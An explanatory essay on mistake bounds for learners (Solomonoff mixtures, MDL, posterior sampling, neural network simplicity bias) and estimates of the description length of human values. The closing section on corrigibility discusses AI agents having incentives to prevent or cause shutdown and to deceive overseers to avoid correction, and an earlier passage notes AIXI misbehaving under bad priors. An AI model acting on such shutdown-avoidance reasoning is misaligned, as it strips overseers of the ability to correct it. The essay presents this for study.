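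Noise also slows learning. In an example of Hutter's, a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen by a fixed rule that the player does not know. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. Each bet costs $3 and returns $5 for a correct guess, so the player profits if fewer than 40% of the guesses are wrong. A player who knew the rule would be wrong a third of the time. By Hutter's bound, the learner can expect to be in profit after at most about 229 rounds per bit of K, which is about 4,600 rounds if K is 20 bits and 229,000 if K is 1,000 bits.

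### What the total does not limit

Like a mistake bound, the bound on total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. If K is 1,000 bits, the mixture's probability is wrong by 0.5 or more in at most 1,386 rounds on average, and by 0.1 or more in at most about 34,700 rounds.

The bound limits the total error, so the error on any particular round can still be large. Suppose a target produces 1s for a trillion rounds and 0s from then on. Its program is only a little longer than the program for 1s forever, because the number one trillion has a short description. By the end of the trillion rounds, the mixture assigns very high probability to another 1, so its next prediction is almost as wrong as possible. That round adds nearly 1 to the sum of squared errors, but the bound allows a sum of up to 347 for a target of 1,000 bits, so the guarantee still holds. A hypothesis could even describe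 an agent that deliberately chooses the round on which it first deviates.

### The mixture is uncomputable

No computer can calculate the mixture's predictions exactly, and a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between this goal and the demand that a universal predictor be computable itself. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that contradicts its prediction in every round, as in Legg's theorem, so the predictor never learns that computable sequence.

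Solomonoff relaxed the second demand, as did Leonid Levin, who later made the theory rigorous. They allowed hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. The probabilities of such a hypothesis may sum to less than 1, because its program may stop producing output. The mixture of all these hypotheses is one of them, so Putnam's construction no longer excludes it from the class.

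Sterkenburg argues that this gains less than it seems to. The mixture's prediction for the next symbol is a ratio of two probabilities, and he proves that no program can approximate these ratios from below. If one could, it could examine ever longer runs of 1s until it confirmed that the mixture gave another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0 at that point and start a new run. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture favours the wrong symbol infinitely often, contradicting the total bound. A program can at best produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, with no way to tell when they have settled.

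Solomonoff answered that his method can still be a "gold standard" for practical methods, which approximate it by limiting the computation. Sterkenburg objected that every computable predictor is such an approximation for some choice of reference machine and computation limit. No computable predictor has the full guarantee, no matter how much computation it is allowed.

For mistake bounds, a better reply is to use a smaller mixture. Hutter proves his theorems for any finite or countable list of hypotheses with positive weights that sum to 1. He notes that the predictions are quick to compute if the list contains only finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. The bound of ln(1/w) on excess loss is still guaranteed, but only for targets on the list.

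### The bound depends on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine. By the invariance theorem, if a c-bit program can translate between two machines in either direction, any target's complexity on one is within c bits of its complexity on the other. Changing the machine therefore raises the mistake bound for a deterministic target by at most c.

Theorists who study infinite sequences can ignore a constant, but it matters to a developer who is counting corrections. A 6-kilobyte translator is 48,000 bits long, nearly five times the 10,000 bits that the optimistic estimate allows for the intended behaviour. Sterkenburg also points out that if the two machines are chosen after the target, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". The intended behaviour of an AI system takes a single bit to specify on a machine designed for the purpose, and more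 than a billion bits on some other machine.

The dependence on the choice of machine is worse for predictors that only approximate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on sequences from one machine's mixture and tested on targets weighted by another machine's prior. Its average-case guarantee still holds, but with constants that grow exponentially with the length of the translator. The paper bounds the ratio of the two machines' weights for the same target by 4^c, where c is the translator's length in bits. For a 100-bit translator, this bound exceeds 10^60.

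One response is to agree on a reference machine, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal one, chosen to keep the hidden constants small. People could still write programs in the languages they prefer, and the interpreters would count as part of each learner's background information. The paper's bounds explicitly include the influence of that information, so a translator still affects them.

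*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead averages over machines, using a prior over them. It shows that if this prior includes every universal machine, averaging gives the same class of predictors as using single machines. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a prior. The paper also acknowledges that the error bounds of Solomonoff's method are "finite but arbitrarily large" on any particular sequence.

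Defenders of the method can also answer the objection about the choice of machine by pointing out that the mixture converges to the target's probabilities whichever machine it uses. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot combine this reply with an appeal to computable approximations to answer the objection about computability, because no computable approximation converges in the way the full mixture does.

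Convergence also depends on the learner seeing the correct symbol in every round, whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. AIXI explores too little to correct a bad prior, so the prior's bias can last forever. They construct two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. An AI system has a similar problem if it never tries a certain response and so gets no feedback on it.

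### The dispute over simplicity

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the preference for short programs from the assumption that the history of the world is the output of a universal machine running a random program, with each bit decided by a fair coin. A program of L bits then has probability 2^(-L), so hypotheses with short programs get more weight. In this version, a hypothesis's weight is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it, so 1,024 programs of 1,010 bits count as much as one of 1,000 bits. The proof of the total bound is the same.

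The post calls the usual weights, 2^(-K), "ultimately arbitrary", but gives one argument for them. If a program can approximate another prior's weights from below, the bound on total error with the 2^(-K) weights is higher than the bound with that prior by at most a constant, for every target. The constant depends on the other prior, however, so it can be large for a prior designed with a particular target in mind.

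Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. He notes that feeding the machine random input from many sources other than a fair coin gives the same family of predictors, even though a program's length then no longer fixes its probability. The positive weight on every computable target guarantees convergence, and a preference for short programs adds nothing to that guarantee. Any predictor also corresponds to some code in which the hypotheses it favours have short descriptions, so advice to prefer simple hypotheses is empty until someone specifies the code.

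This is persuasive about convergence, but the number of mistakes depends on the target's weight. Simplicity helps if the targets that come up in practice have short programs on the chosen machine, and the theorem does not imply that they do. Sterkenburg advises working out which assumptions a particular learning method makes and what kind of data they suit.

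## Learners that keep one rule, and whether neural networks are among them

The weighted vote and the Bayes mixture run every surviving hypothesis in every round, which is impractical for most large classes. Practical learners usually predict with a single hypothesis. They give each hypothesis h the score w(h) × h(x), where h(x) is the probability that h assigned to the data so far, and follow the one with the highest score. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori choice. It is also called minimum description length (MDL), because the highest-scoring hypothesis minimizes log2(1/w(h)) + log2(1/h(x)), which is the number of bits needed to describe h plus the number needed to encode the data using h. If the hypotheses are deterministic and the feedback is perfect, the learner follows the shortest hypothesis that fits every answer so far.

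A learner that keeps a single hypothesis starts from the same prior weights as the vote, but its mistake bound is exponentially worse. For a target of L bits, the vote makes at most L mistakes, while the single-hypothesis learner can make 2^L - 1.

### A million rivals

This example adapts one from Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 hypotheses with equal weights, so each has a 20-bit description. The target answers 1 on every case. Each of the other 1,048,575 hypotheses answers 0 on a single case, different for each hypothesis, and 1 on all others. The learner breaks ties by going down a fixed list, and the target is last on it.

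The adversary presents the rivals' special cases in the order of the list. In round 1, the single-hypothesis learner follows the first rival, answers 0, and drops that rival after the correction. It then follows the second rival, whose special case comes next, and is wrong again. This continues until only the target remains, by which point the learner has made 1,048,575 mistakes.

The vote makes at most one mistake on the same cases. In round 1, one hypothesis predicts 0 and the other 1,048,575 predict 1. The hypothesis that disagrees can change the vote only when it holds half of the surviving weight, which happens only when two hypotheses are left. In Poland and Hutter's version, each rival hypothesis stays wrong after its first error, but this makes no difference because both learners have already dropped it.

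A single-hypothesis learner always predicts with a hypothesis that fits the data so far and weighs at least as much as the target. Each mistake rules out that hypothesis, which removes at least the target's weight, 2^-L, from the total. The weights sum to at most 1 and the target is never ruled out, so the learner makes at most 2^L - 1 mistakes. When a weighted vote makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight is removed, so the vote makes at most L mistakes. For a 40-bit target, the limits are about 1.1 trillion mistakes for the single-hypothesis learner and 40 for the vote.

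Few problems are as bad as this example, because one correction often refutes many rivals at once. If each rival instead answered every case by tossing a coin, each round would eliminate about half of the remaining rivals, and the single-hypothesis learner would make about 11 mistakes on average, even with the target last on the list.

### The gap with noisy feedback

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that the gap persists when hypotheses assign probabilities. They assume only that the list of hypotheses is countable and contains the target. They measure the expected squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over both symbols and all rounds. This total is at most ln(1/w(target)) for the mixture, and they prove that it is at most 21/w(target) for the learner that keeps the best-scoring hypothesis. For a 20-bit target, the first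 bound is about 14 and the second is about 22 million.

A more careful learner finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol and compares the scores. Its error bound is lower, at 1/w + ln(1/w), but still exponential in the target's length. In the example above, the best explanation of a 0 and the best explanation of a 1 have equal weight for 1,048,575 rounds, so this learner gives each symbol probability 1/2 throughout. Its total squared error is about 524,000, compared with about 1.3 for the mixture.

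The 1/w comes from the way the scores add up. Under the mixture, the scores of a sequence's two continuations sum to the score of the sequence itself, as probabilities should. The best-hypothesis scores can sum to more, because different hypotheses may score best depending on whether the next symbol is 0 or 1. The learner has to divide by the total to get a probability, which adds to its log loss. The excess, summed over all sequences and rounds, is at most 1. But the target can give a sequence a probability up to 1/w times its score, so the expected extra log loss can be as large as 1/w.

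A finite total still implies that the learner's predictions converge to the target's with probability 1, but the learner need not find the target. Suppose the target always produces 0 and has weight 1/8, while a rival with weight 7/8 predicts 1 with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The rival's score never falls below 0.25, while the target's stays at 1/8, so the learner follows the rival forever, even though its predictions approach the target's.

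The result also covers learners that answer separate cases. In *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, Poland and Hutter (2005) let an arbitrary mechanism choose the cases and require only that the answers follow the target's probabilities. The bound is again 21/w. The guarantee therefore still holds when users bring a different kind of case, but Poland and Hutter consider 1/w too large for the bound to be useful in practice when the class is large.

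### When the gap closes

The known conditions for closing the gap concern repeated tosses of one coin. Each hypothesis is a possible probability of heads, and the learner predicts the next toss.

Even this class can produce the exponential total. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) gives an example in which the target is a fair coin and the other hypotheses have probabilities 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, the single-hypothesis learner's total squared error is at least about 12,500. Poland and Hutter observe that the error seems to depend more on the positions and weights of the false hypotheses than on the weight of the true one.

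These errors are less harmful than the ones in the first example. Poland and Hutter show that, after n tosses of a coin, the expected squared error in the next prediction is small for any arrangement of rivals. For a 20-bit target and a million tosses, their bound is about 0.00011, equivalent to predicting 0.51 instead of 0.50. The total grows large only because the error shrinks so slowly for an extremely long time. They consider this tolerable, but they consider the first example critical, since the error there stays large for about 1/w rounds.

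For coins, they prove that the total itself falls to the order of L under either of two conditions:

- Rivals close to the truth have long descriptions. Halving the distance from the true probability must raise the shortest available description by at least some fixed number of bits. This holds, for example, if the hypotheses are all the finite binary fractions and each one's description is at least as long as its string of digits. In their simulations of such a class, the total was at most about L/2.
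- There are few hypotheses. With N of them, the total is at most a constant times N + L, which is useful for choosing between five theories and useless for a choice among 2^20.

Poland and Hutter could not settle whether the gap closes when the weights come from Kolmogorov complexity. The answer depends at least partly on the reference machine. They construct a universal machine that uses all but one of its N-bit inputs for the fair coin and its closely spaced rivals, and the remaining one as a prefix for ordinary programs. On this machine, the total is of order 2^N. The machine is not especially strange if N is small, since it can run any ordinary program with only N extra bits.

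They argue, without giving a full proof, that the positive results extend to independent draws from any fixed source. All of these results rely on every coin toss being evidence about every hypothesis. In the million-rival example, each case is evidence about only one rival. A system with many rare, unrelated failures is closer to that example than to the coin.

### Is a trained network the best-scoring hypothesis?

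Poland and Hutter describe training a neural network with regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, as an approximate search for an MDL hypothesis, after which only the resulting network makes predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has likewise compared searching for a network to searching for the single best hypothesis.

Training a neural network with a penalty on large parameters resembles choosing the single rule that gives the shortest total description of the data. It minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the answers with the network's help, and the penalty acts as the length of the network's own description. The comparison is approximate, because training usually finds a good solution near its starting point and cannot guarantee the best one overall. If the comparison holds, the network's mistake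 bound is 2^L, which is too large to be useful in practice.

But the comparison treats each parameter setting as a hypothesis, whereas mistakes depend on behaviour. Many settings produce identical behaviour, and some behaviours come from far more settings than others. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 10^11 bits of parameters. If fixing only 10,000 of those bits is enough to produce a behaviour, that behaviour occupies at least a 2^(-10,000) share of all settings. A behaviour that requires fixing a billion bits may occupy a far smaller share. Giving every setting equal weight can therefore strongly favour simple behaviours.

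With equal weights, every setting that fits the data perfectly has the same score. An enormous number of settings then tie for the best score, and the training procedure picks one. In the million-rival example, the tie-breaking rule alone determines whether the learner makes 1,048,575 mistakes or none.

### Drawing a rule at random

A natural way to break the tie is for the learner to draw one surviving hypothesis at random in each round, with probability proportional to its weight, and use it to predict. A hypothesis's share of the surviving weight is its posterior probability, so the learner is sampling from the posterior.

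If rules holding a fraction p of the surviving weight give the wrong answer in some round, the learner makes a mistake with probability p. The correction then multiplies the surviving weight by 1 - p, which is at most e^(-p). Since the surviving weight never falls below w(target), the sum of p over all rounds is at most ln(1/w(target)), or about 0.69L. This sum is the expected number of mistakes. The learner is the randomised version of the weighted vote with perfect feedback, and it makes about 13.4 mistakes on average in the million-rival example.

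So a learner can keep one rule at a time and still have a guarantee proportional to L. The exponential penalty comes from selecting rules in a way that can systematically favor wrong ones over the target.

This guarantee requires that the cases do not depend on the rule the learner has drawn. Suppose testers instead examine the current rule and report a case on which it fails, and the learner draws a new rule only when a report arrives. In the million-rival example, every rival fails somewhere, so the testers always find a failure until the learner draws the target. On average that takes about 524,000 corrections. The vote avoids this problem because the majority is right on every case while many rivals remain. Developers who employ people to attack each version of a model before release are in the same position as the learner that keeps one rule. Failures found in ordinary use, by users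 who would have asked any version the same questions, are closer to the conditions of the 0.69L bound.

### Do networks behave like random draws?

The physicist Ard Louis and his collaborators have argued since 2018 that they nearly do. That year, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis repeatedly set the parameters of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs at random, and recorded which of the 2^128 possible functions it computed each time. Some functions came up far more often than others, and the frequent ones were simple by a measure based on data compression.

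That experiment concerns networks before training. In 2020 Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis compared how often gradient descent, the standard training method, arrived at a given function with that function's posterior probability. The two agreed closely across several architectures and small datasets, and the paper's title describes gradient descent as "almost" a Bayesian sampler.

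Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis published the most recent work in this line in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They varied the strength of the networks' initial bias towards simple functions by moving the random starting parameters from an orderly regime towards a chaotic one. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, they could then predict the results of training by combining this bias with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They concluded that the bias offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions with complexity, and that this, together with structure in the data, is central to why networks generalise.

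This is good evidence against treating a trained network as an arbitrary choice among the rules that fit, but weaker evidence for a mistake bound. The bound tolerates some deviation from exact sampling. If training arrives at wrong rules with at most ten times their posterior probability in every round, the expected number of mistakes is at most 6.9L, ten times the bound for exact sampling. But two probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude can agree closely overall and still differ tenfold or more on individual rules, and a single rule that training favours a millionfold could break the bound. The experiments also used small networks and simple tasks, where it is feasible to estimate a function's probability.

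Even if neural networks prefer simple functions, that preference would favour a simple proxy rule as readily as a simple target. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 paper among others, but says researchers still debate whether arguments from simplicity hold for networks with far more parameters than data.

### Measuring the description length of a trained network

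Yang and colleagues propose a measure that can be computed from a training run. A sender and a receiver both have the training images and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, using as many bits for each block as the log loss on it of a network trained on the earlier blocks. The receiver decodes the block, trains an identical network on everything received so far, and uses that network to decode the next block.

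The total cost is the prequential code length. Subtracting the final network's log loss on the same labels gives the prequential regret. If the successive networks pay 6,000 bits for the labels and the final network encodes them in 500, the regret is 5,500 bits. (A related measure, excess description length, subtracts the final network's loss on test data instead.)

The successive networks form an online learner that keeps one rule at a time. As with the mixture, each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the prequential code length, so the number of wrong predictions is at most that length in bits, which is 6,000 in this example. The regret corresponds to the mixture's excess loss in Solomonoff's theory. Theory limits the mixture's excess loss in advance, but researchers can only measure a network's regret afterwards, on the data they used.

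Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained parameters. The intuition, which Blier and Ollivier had already described informally, is that the transmitted bits must contain the trained network, because the receiver ends up with it as well as the labels. Description length here is measured with a code that gives short codewords to parameters that the training procedure often produces, given the inputs. If training involves randomness, the bound leaves out the bits that only record random choices. Nobody can write this code down for a real network, because the distribution of its trained parameters has no known formula.

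The theorem also assumes that the network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as they would get from an observer who knows the source of the data, the training procedure, the inputs and the trained parameters. Yang and colleagues cannot check this assumption directly, but they expect it to hold when the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its parameters reveal the labels.

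The theorem has two limitations as a source of mistake bounds. One is that it gives only a lower bound on the regret. A measured regret of 5,500 bits is therefore evidence that the parameters have a description of at most about that length. A developer would need an upper bound on the regret that follows from a short description of the target, and the theorem does not provide one.

The other limitation is that the description length measures how much of the randomness in the labels the parameters absorb, so the theorem gives no information about the length of the rule. Under the theorem's code, the description length cannot exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the inputs are known, because the parameters depend on the data only through the inputs and labels. For example, suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The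 remaining uncertainty is about 4,690 bits, whether the rule behind the labels takes 100 bits to describe or a million. In the setting of the mistake bound, where the target is deterministic and the feedback perfect, the uncertainty is zero. The description length is then also zero, and the assumption holds only if the network assigns probability 1 to every training label.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on test errors from the regret, but as stated it excludes nothing. Their proof counts the choice of training examples as part of the description, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose a network gets every training image right and every test image wrong. A random split of the 60,000 images would put all the errors in the test set with a probability of about 2^(-39,000). The limit rules out an outcome only if its probability falls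 below a threshold, and the threshold is always smaller than this probability. Their version for randomised training has the same problem.

The experiments do not depend on these proofs. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with different depths and training settings. Among the networks that fitted their training data well, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error. An earlier estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had a correlation of 0.08 with the same gap. The relationship was similar for 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100, except for three that had barely learned their training data and had negative regret.

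A high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap is not very surprising, because both subtract a training loss from a kind of test loss. In the regret, each block's loss is measured on labels the network has not yet trained on, and the final training loss is subtracted. The regret is a convenient way to estimate the gap without a separate test set, but the correlation does not establish that compression causes generalisation. Yang and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

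### The steps from theorem to network

An argument that a trained network needs only about L corrections has to pass through several claims, and they have very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The weighted vote makes at most L mistakes | Proved |
| A learner that keeps the best-scoring rule can make 2^L - 1 mistakes | Proved |
| A learner that keeps a randomly drawn rule makes at most 0.69L mistakes on average, if the cases do not depend on the draw | Proved |
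| Random parameter settings usually produce simple functions | Measured in small networks |
| Gradient descent finds functions about as often as a random draw from the posterior would | Measured in small networks on simple tasks |
| Both measurements carry over to large language models | Assumed |
| Each correction has the effect of a new draw | Assumed |

The last assumption may be the weakest. The experiments on sampling train networks from random starting points, but developers who patch a model usually continue from its existing parameters, because retraining a large model after every failure would cost far too much. If continued training makes the smallest change that fixes the reported case, the model's behaviour may change only on that case and a few similar ones, leaving all the unreported failures in place. Corrections would then remove one error at a time, as in the million-rival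 example, even if the network's first training run had been a perfect random draw.

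## How many bits human values or intended behaviour might take

The weighted vote's mistake bound equals L, the description length of the intended behaviour. Nobody has measured L. Writers on AI safety disagree about its size by several orders of magnitude, and few give a figure.

The simplest case is a learner that starts with no knowledge of people, language or the physical world, so the description has to supply everything the intended behaviour depends on. The description also has to be written in something like an ordinary programming language, because its length L depends on the reference machine.

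### The complexity-of-value thesis

The best-known argument for a large L comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his Arbital article *Complexity of value*, he considers an AI that must do the right thing without getting any more information from humans after its designers finish it. He claims that its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

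Yudkowsky's main example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and novelty. Yudkowsky argues that these values do not reduce to one another. For example, more freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would find something more effective than freedom, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. He concludes that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python.

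As plain text, Frankena's list has about 600 characters, or 4,900 bits, but it is useful only to a reader who already knows what friendship is. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an AI trying to learn what "worthwhile happiness" means. It proposes tiny algorithms that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each correction reveals a preference that the earlier answers did not imply. In online learning, each rejected proposal counts as a mistake, and if the thesis is right, the AI will make many of them.

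He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a short core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection trained humans to find fruit and avoid snakes, and they ended up able to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on several kinds of moral problem may still fail on the next kind.

Yudkowsky argues that no clever principle will compress human values, and his argument relies partly on counting. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so only about one 1,000-byte string in 2^79 has a description of 990 bytes or less. But this applies to strings chosen at random. Human values are the product of evolution and history, and the output of a process can have a much shorter description than its appearance suggests. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has no general proof that all such compressions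 fail.

The numbers in the article are also small. Its example of an exact specification of worthwhile happiness has 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, which is less than the 10,000 bits in the optimistic estimate for all of the intended behaviour. A page of Python with 50 lines of 80 characters has 32,000 bits. The thesis could therefore be true with L at 100,000, and the weighted vote would make at most 100,000 mistakes. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who hoped to program the right goal by hand. A description can be far too long to program by hand and still be short for a learner.

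He also claims that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, for example if the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious to enjoy the result. The wiki page *Complexity of value*, on the forum LessWrong, compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly. A ten-digit number takes only 34 bits, so a target can be fragile even if its description is very short.

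Fragility has little effect on the number of mistakes. Suppose developers correct the system only when its response is unacceptable, and several rules never give an unacceptable response. No correction eliminates those rules, so if their prior weights sum to W, the proof for the weighted vote gives a ceiling of log2(1/W) mistakes. If only a single rule of 8,000 bits is acceptable, the ceiling is 8,000. If the last 400 bits can take any value, 2^400 rules are acceptable, but the ceiling falls only to 7,600. Fragility has a much larger effect on the harm done by a mistake that nobody corrects.

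### Lower bounds on reaching agreement

Nayebi (2026) argues mathematically in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that aligning AI with many values takes a lot of communication. His model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that scores every state between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior over the states and its own partial knowledge of which one is real. The agents exchange messages until, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 - δ. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computation and communicate without noise. Nayebi reasons that if even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, agreement in practice can only take more.

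In his most general theorem, he claims that for some objectives and priors, every method of communicating needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε).

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the full proof. On each task, every agent privately holds a random whole number from a range of 2^n values, and the score is the sum of these numbers divided by 2^(n+1). Before two agents can agree on the expected score, one has to tell the other roughly what its number is. This takes at least log2((1 - δ)/2ε) bits, or about 5.6 bits when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Each task has its own numbers, so M tasks need M times as many bits.

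The N² comes from counting these bits separately for every pair of agents, and it appears to be too high. With 100 agents and one task, there are 4,950 pairs, which need about 27,600 bits at 5.6 bits each. Suppose instead that 99 agents each round their number to 6 bits and send it to the hundredth agent, which adds up all 100 rounded numbers and sends the 13-bit total back to each of them. All 100 then agree to within 0.01 after using 1,881 bits. The number of bits this method needs grows only slightly faster than N.

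The factor of M does not have this problem, but it gives little information about L. The objective in the proof is an addition, which takes one line of code, and the agents know it from the start. They use their bits to learn about each other's private numbers. The theorem gives a minimum number of bits for sharing information about M unrelated matters, and it assumes the number of unrelated things that people value. At this rate, even a million of them would require only about 5.6 million bits between one human and one AI. Nayebi's warning is about exponentially large sets of values.

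He gets a much higher bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message changes the relevant likelihoods by at most a constant factor and the agents build a common prior in a particular way. The bound is then proportional to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about a billion, and the number of bits is similar to what it would take to write out a table with an entry for every state. This too is a worst case, with priors and objectives chosen to make the problem hard. A structured target can take fewer bits, because its rule is much shorter than the table.

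Nayebi similarly recommends that developers compress their objectives and look for small sets of values on which people can agree.

### The genome as a ceiling

The case for a moderate L starts from how people acquire their values. Any values they inherit must be encoded in the genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters and takes 2 bits, so the whole genome is about 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes. Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated that natural selection preserves only about a twelfth of it. That leaves some 500 million bits, which also have to specify livers, bones and immune cells.

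People also learn values from their families and cultures, which the genome does not record. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. Adding this to the whole genome gives roughly 7.2 billion bits for one person. Landauer's figure may miss habits and dispositions that people cannot report, but it also includes a great deal that has no bearing on values, such as the layout of a childhood home.

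The figure is for one person. Eight billion people with a billion bits of memory each would add 8 × 10^18 bits if their memories had nothing in common. Their memories overlap a lot, and a description needs to state a shared custom only once, but nobody knows how much this reduces the total.

### Short programs that nobody can run

The genome gives an upper bound on length only for an unusual kind of description, one made up of the DNA, a program that simulates the chemistry of a growing child, and a record of what the child experiences. To find out with this description whether the person would approve of a response, the learner has to simulate the person's development down to the molecules.

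Yudkowsky imagines a more extreme case, a Turing machine with 100 states that re-runs evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one that resembles humanity. A two-symbol machine of that size can be described in about 1,700 bits. If such a machine existed, a weighted vote with unlimited computation would make at most about 1,700 mistakes in learning human values. Yudkowsky excludes such programs from his thesis, which is about specifications that real developers could use. He also objects to what the simulated minds would suffer.

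The mistake bound therefore depends on the length of the shortest program, however slow, while the thesis depends on the length of the shortest program that is fast enough to use. Chess shows how much these lengths can differ. A program that plays perfectly by searching every possible continuation fits on a few pages, but it is far too slow to finish even its first move. The best practical programs need tens of megabytes and still do not play perfectly.

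The genome puts no useful limit on the length of a fast program for human values. An adult brain is fast, but it has roughly 10^14 synapses. Recording their strengths at one bit each would take about 900 times as many bits as storing the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model. Most synapses probably matter little to a person's values, so a fast program for those values could be far shorter.

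### Complex values and simple outcomes

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex but questions whether an AI needs all of them. Dai imagines an alien with every human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with pure pleasure. The alien's values are more complex than ours, yet a powerful AI that acted on them would create a very simple universe.

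Dai suspects that most human desires are easy to satisfy given enough resources, and that perhaps only a few would keep growing with the resources of a whole galaxy. An AI with just those few might give us almost everything we want, and people might be able to write them down by hand. He is unsure of this. The idea would also fail if the values interact, for example if pleasure is worthless without freedom, since the AI would then need both.

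Even if Dai is right, the saving applies mainly to an AI shaping the distant future. An assistant that answers letters or books flights deals almost entirely with easily satisfied desires, such as for courtesy, privacy and not having money wasted. Leaving these out shortens the rule but adds mistakes, and the bound for imperfect hypotheses grows with both the rule's length and its number of mistakes. If the short rule has 10,000 bits and errs 50,000 times, the vote with b = 1/2 can make up to about 145,000 mistakes.

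### Shorter targets

The number of bits needed to specify human values matters a great deal for mistake bounds, which gives developers a reason to look for shorter targets, such as the judgement of one particular person, obedience to instructions, or acceptance of correction. A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that the degree of complexity matters for policy, arguing that no one should commit irrevocably to any specification of human values, long or short.

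Using one person's judgement as the target avoids the problem of combining different people's values. Describing that judgement takes at most about 7.2 billion bits if speed does not matter. The description also reproduces the person's mistakes and prejudices, so it may be longer than a description of what the person would want after careful thought.

A learner must understand instructions before it can obey them, so obedience is a less simple target than it sounds. *Humans Store About 1.5 Megabytes of Information During Language Acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English speaker's knowledge of the language takes about 12.5 million bits. Almost all of this is word meanings, and grammar takes well under a thousand bits. The estimate assumes a space of possible meanings, so a learner with no knowledge of the world would need more. Instructions also leave things out.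 Another comment on the Arbital article gives the example of an AI that is told to paint all the cars pink and must not then fill the galaxy with pink cars. The more the system has to infer what people would object to, the closer this target comes to their values.

### Whether accepting correction is short

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its developers correct it, retrain it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. Yudkowsky himself suggested on another Arbital page, *Hard problem of corrigibility*, that corrigibility might have a compact core. This core would not depend on the details of human values, so aliens who wanted a corrigible AI would want much the same thing.

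Paul Christiano made an early case for aiming at this target in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argued that overseers want to be able to correct their AI, so an AI that tries to do what they prefer will let them. He also argued that a roughly corrigible AI will help its developers make it more corrigible, so they do not have to hit a narrow target exactly. This tolerance for error saves few bits, as the calculation for fragile values showed. The potential saving in length comes from having the rule refer to the overseers and let them supply the rest.

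Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Corrigibility*, tried to write down a goal for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button. An ordinary goal gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and a large reward for shutting down gives it a reason to cause one. If its designers balance the two so that the agent is indifferent, it has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals met all of their requirements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that capable reasoning tends to work against corrigibility, because an agent can achieve almost none of its goals once it has been switched off.

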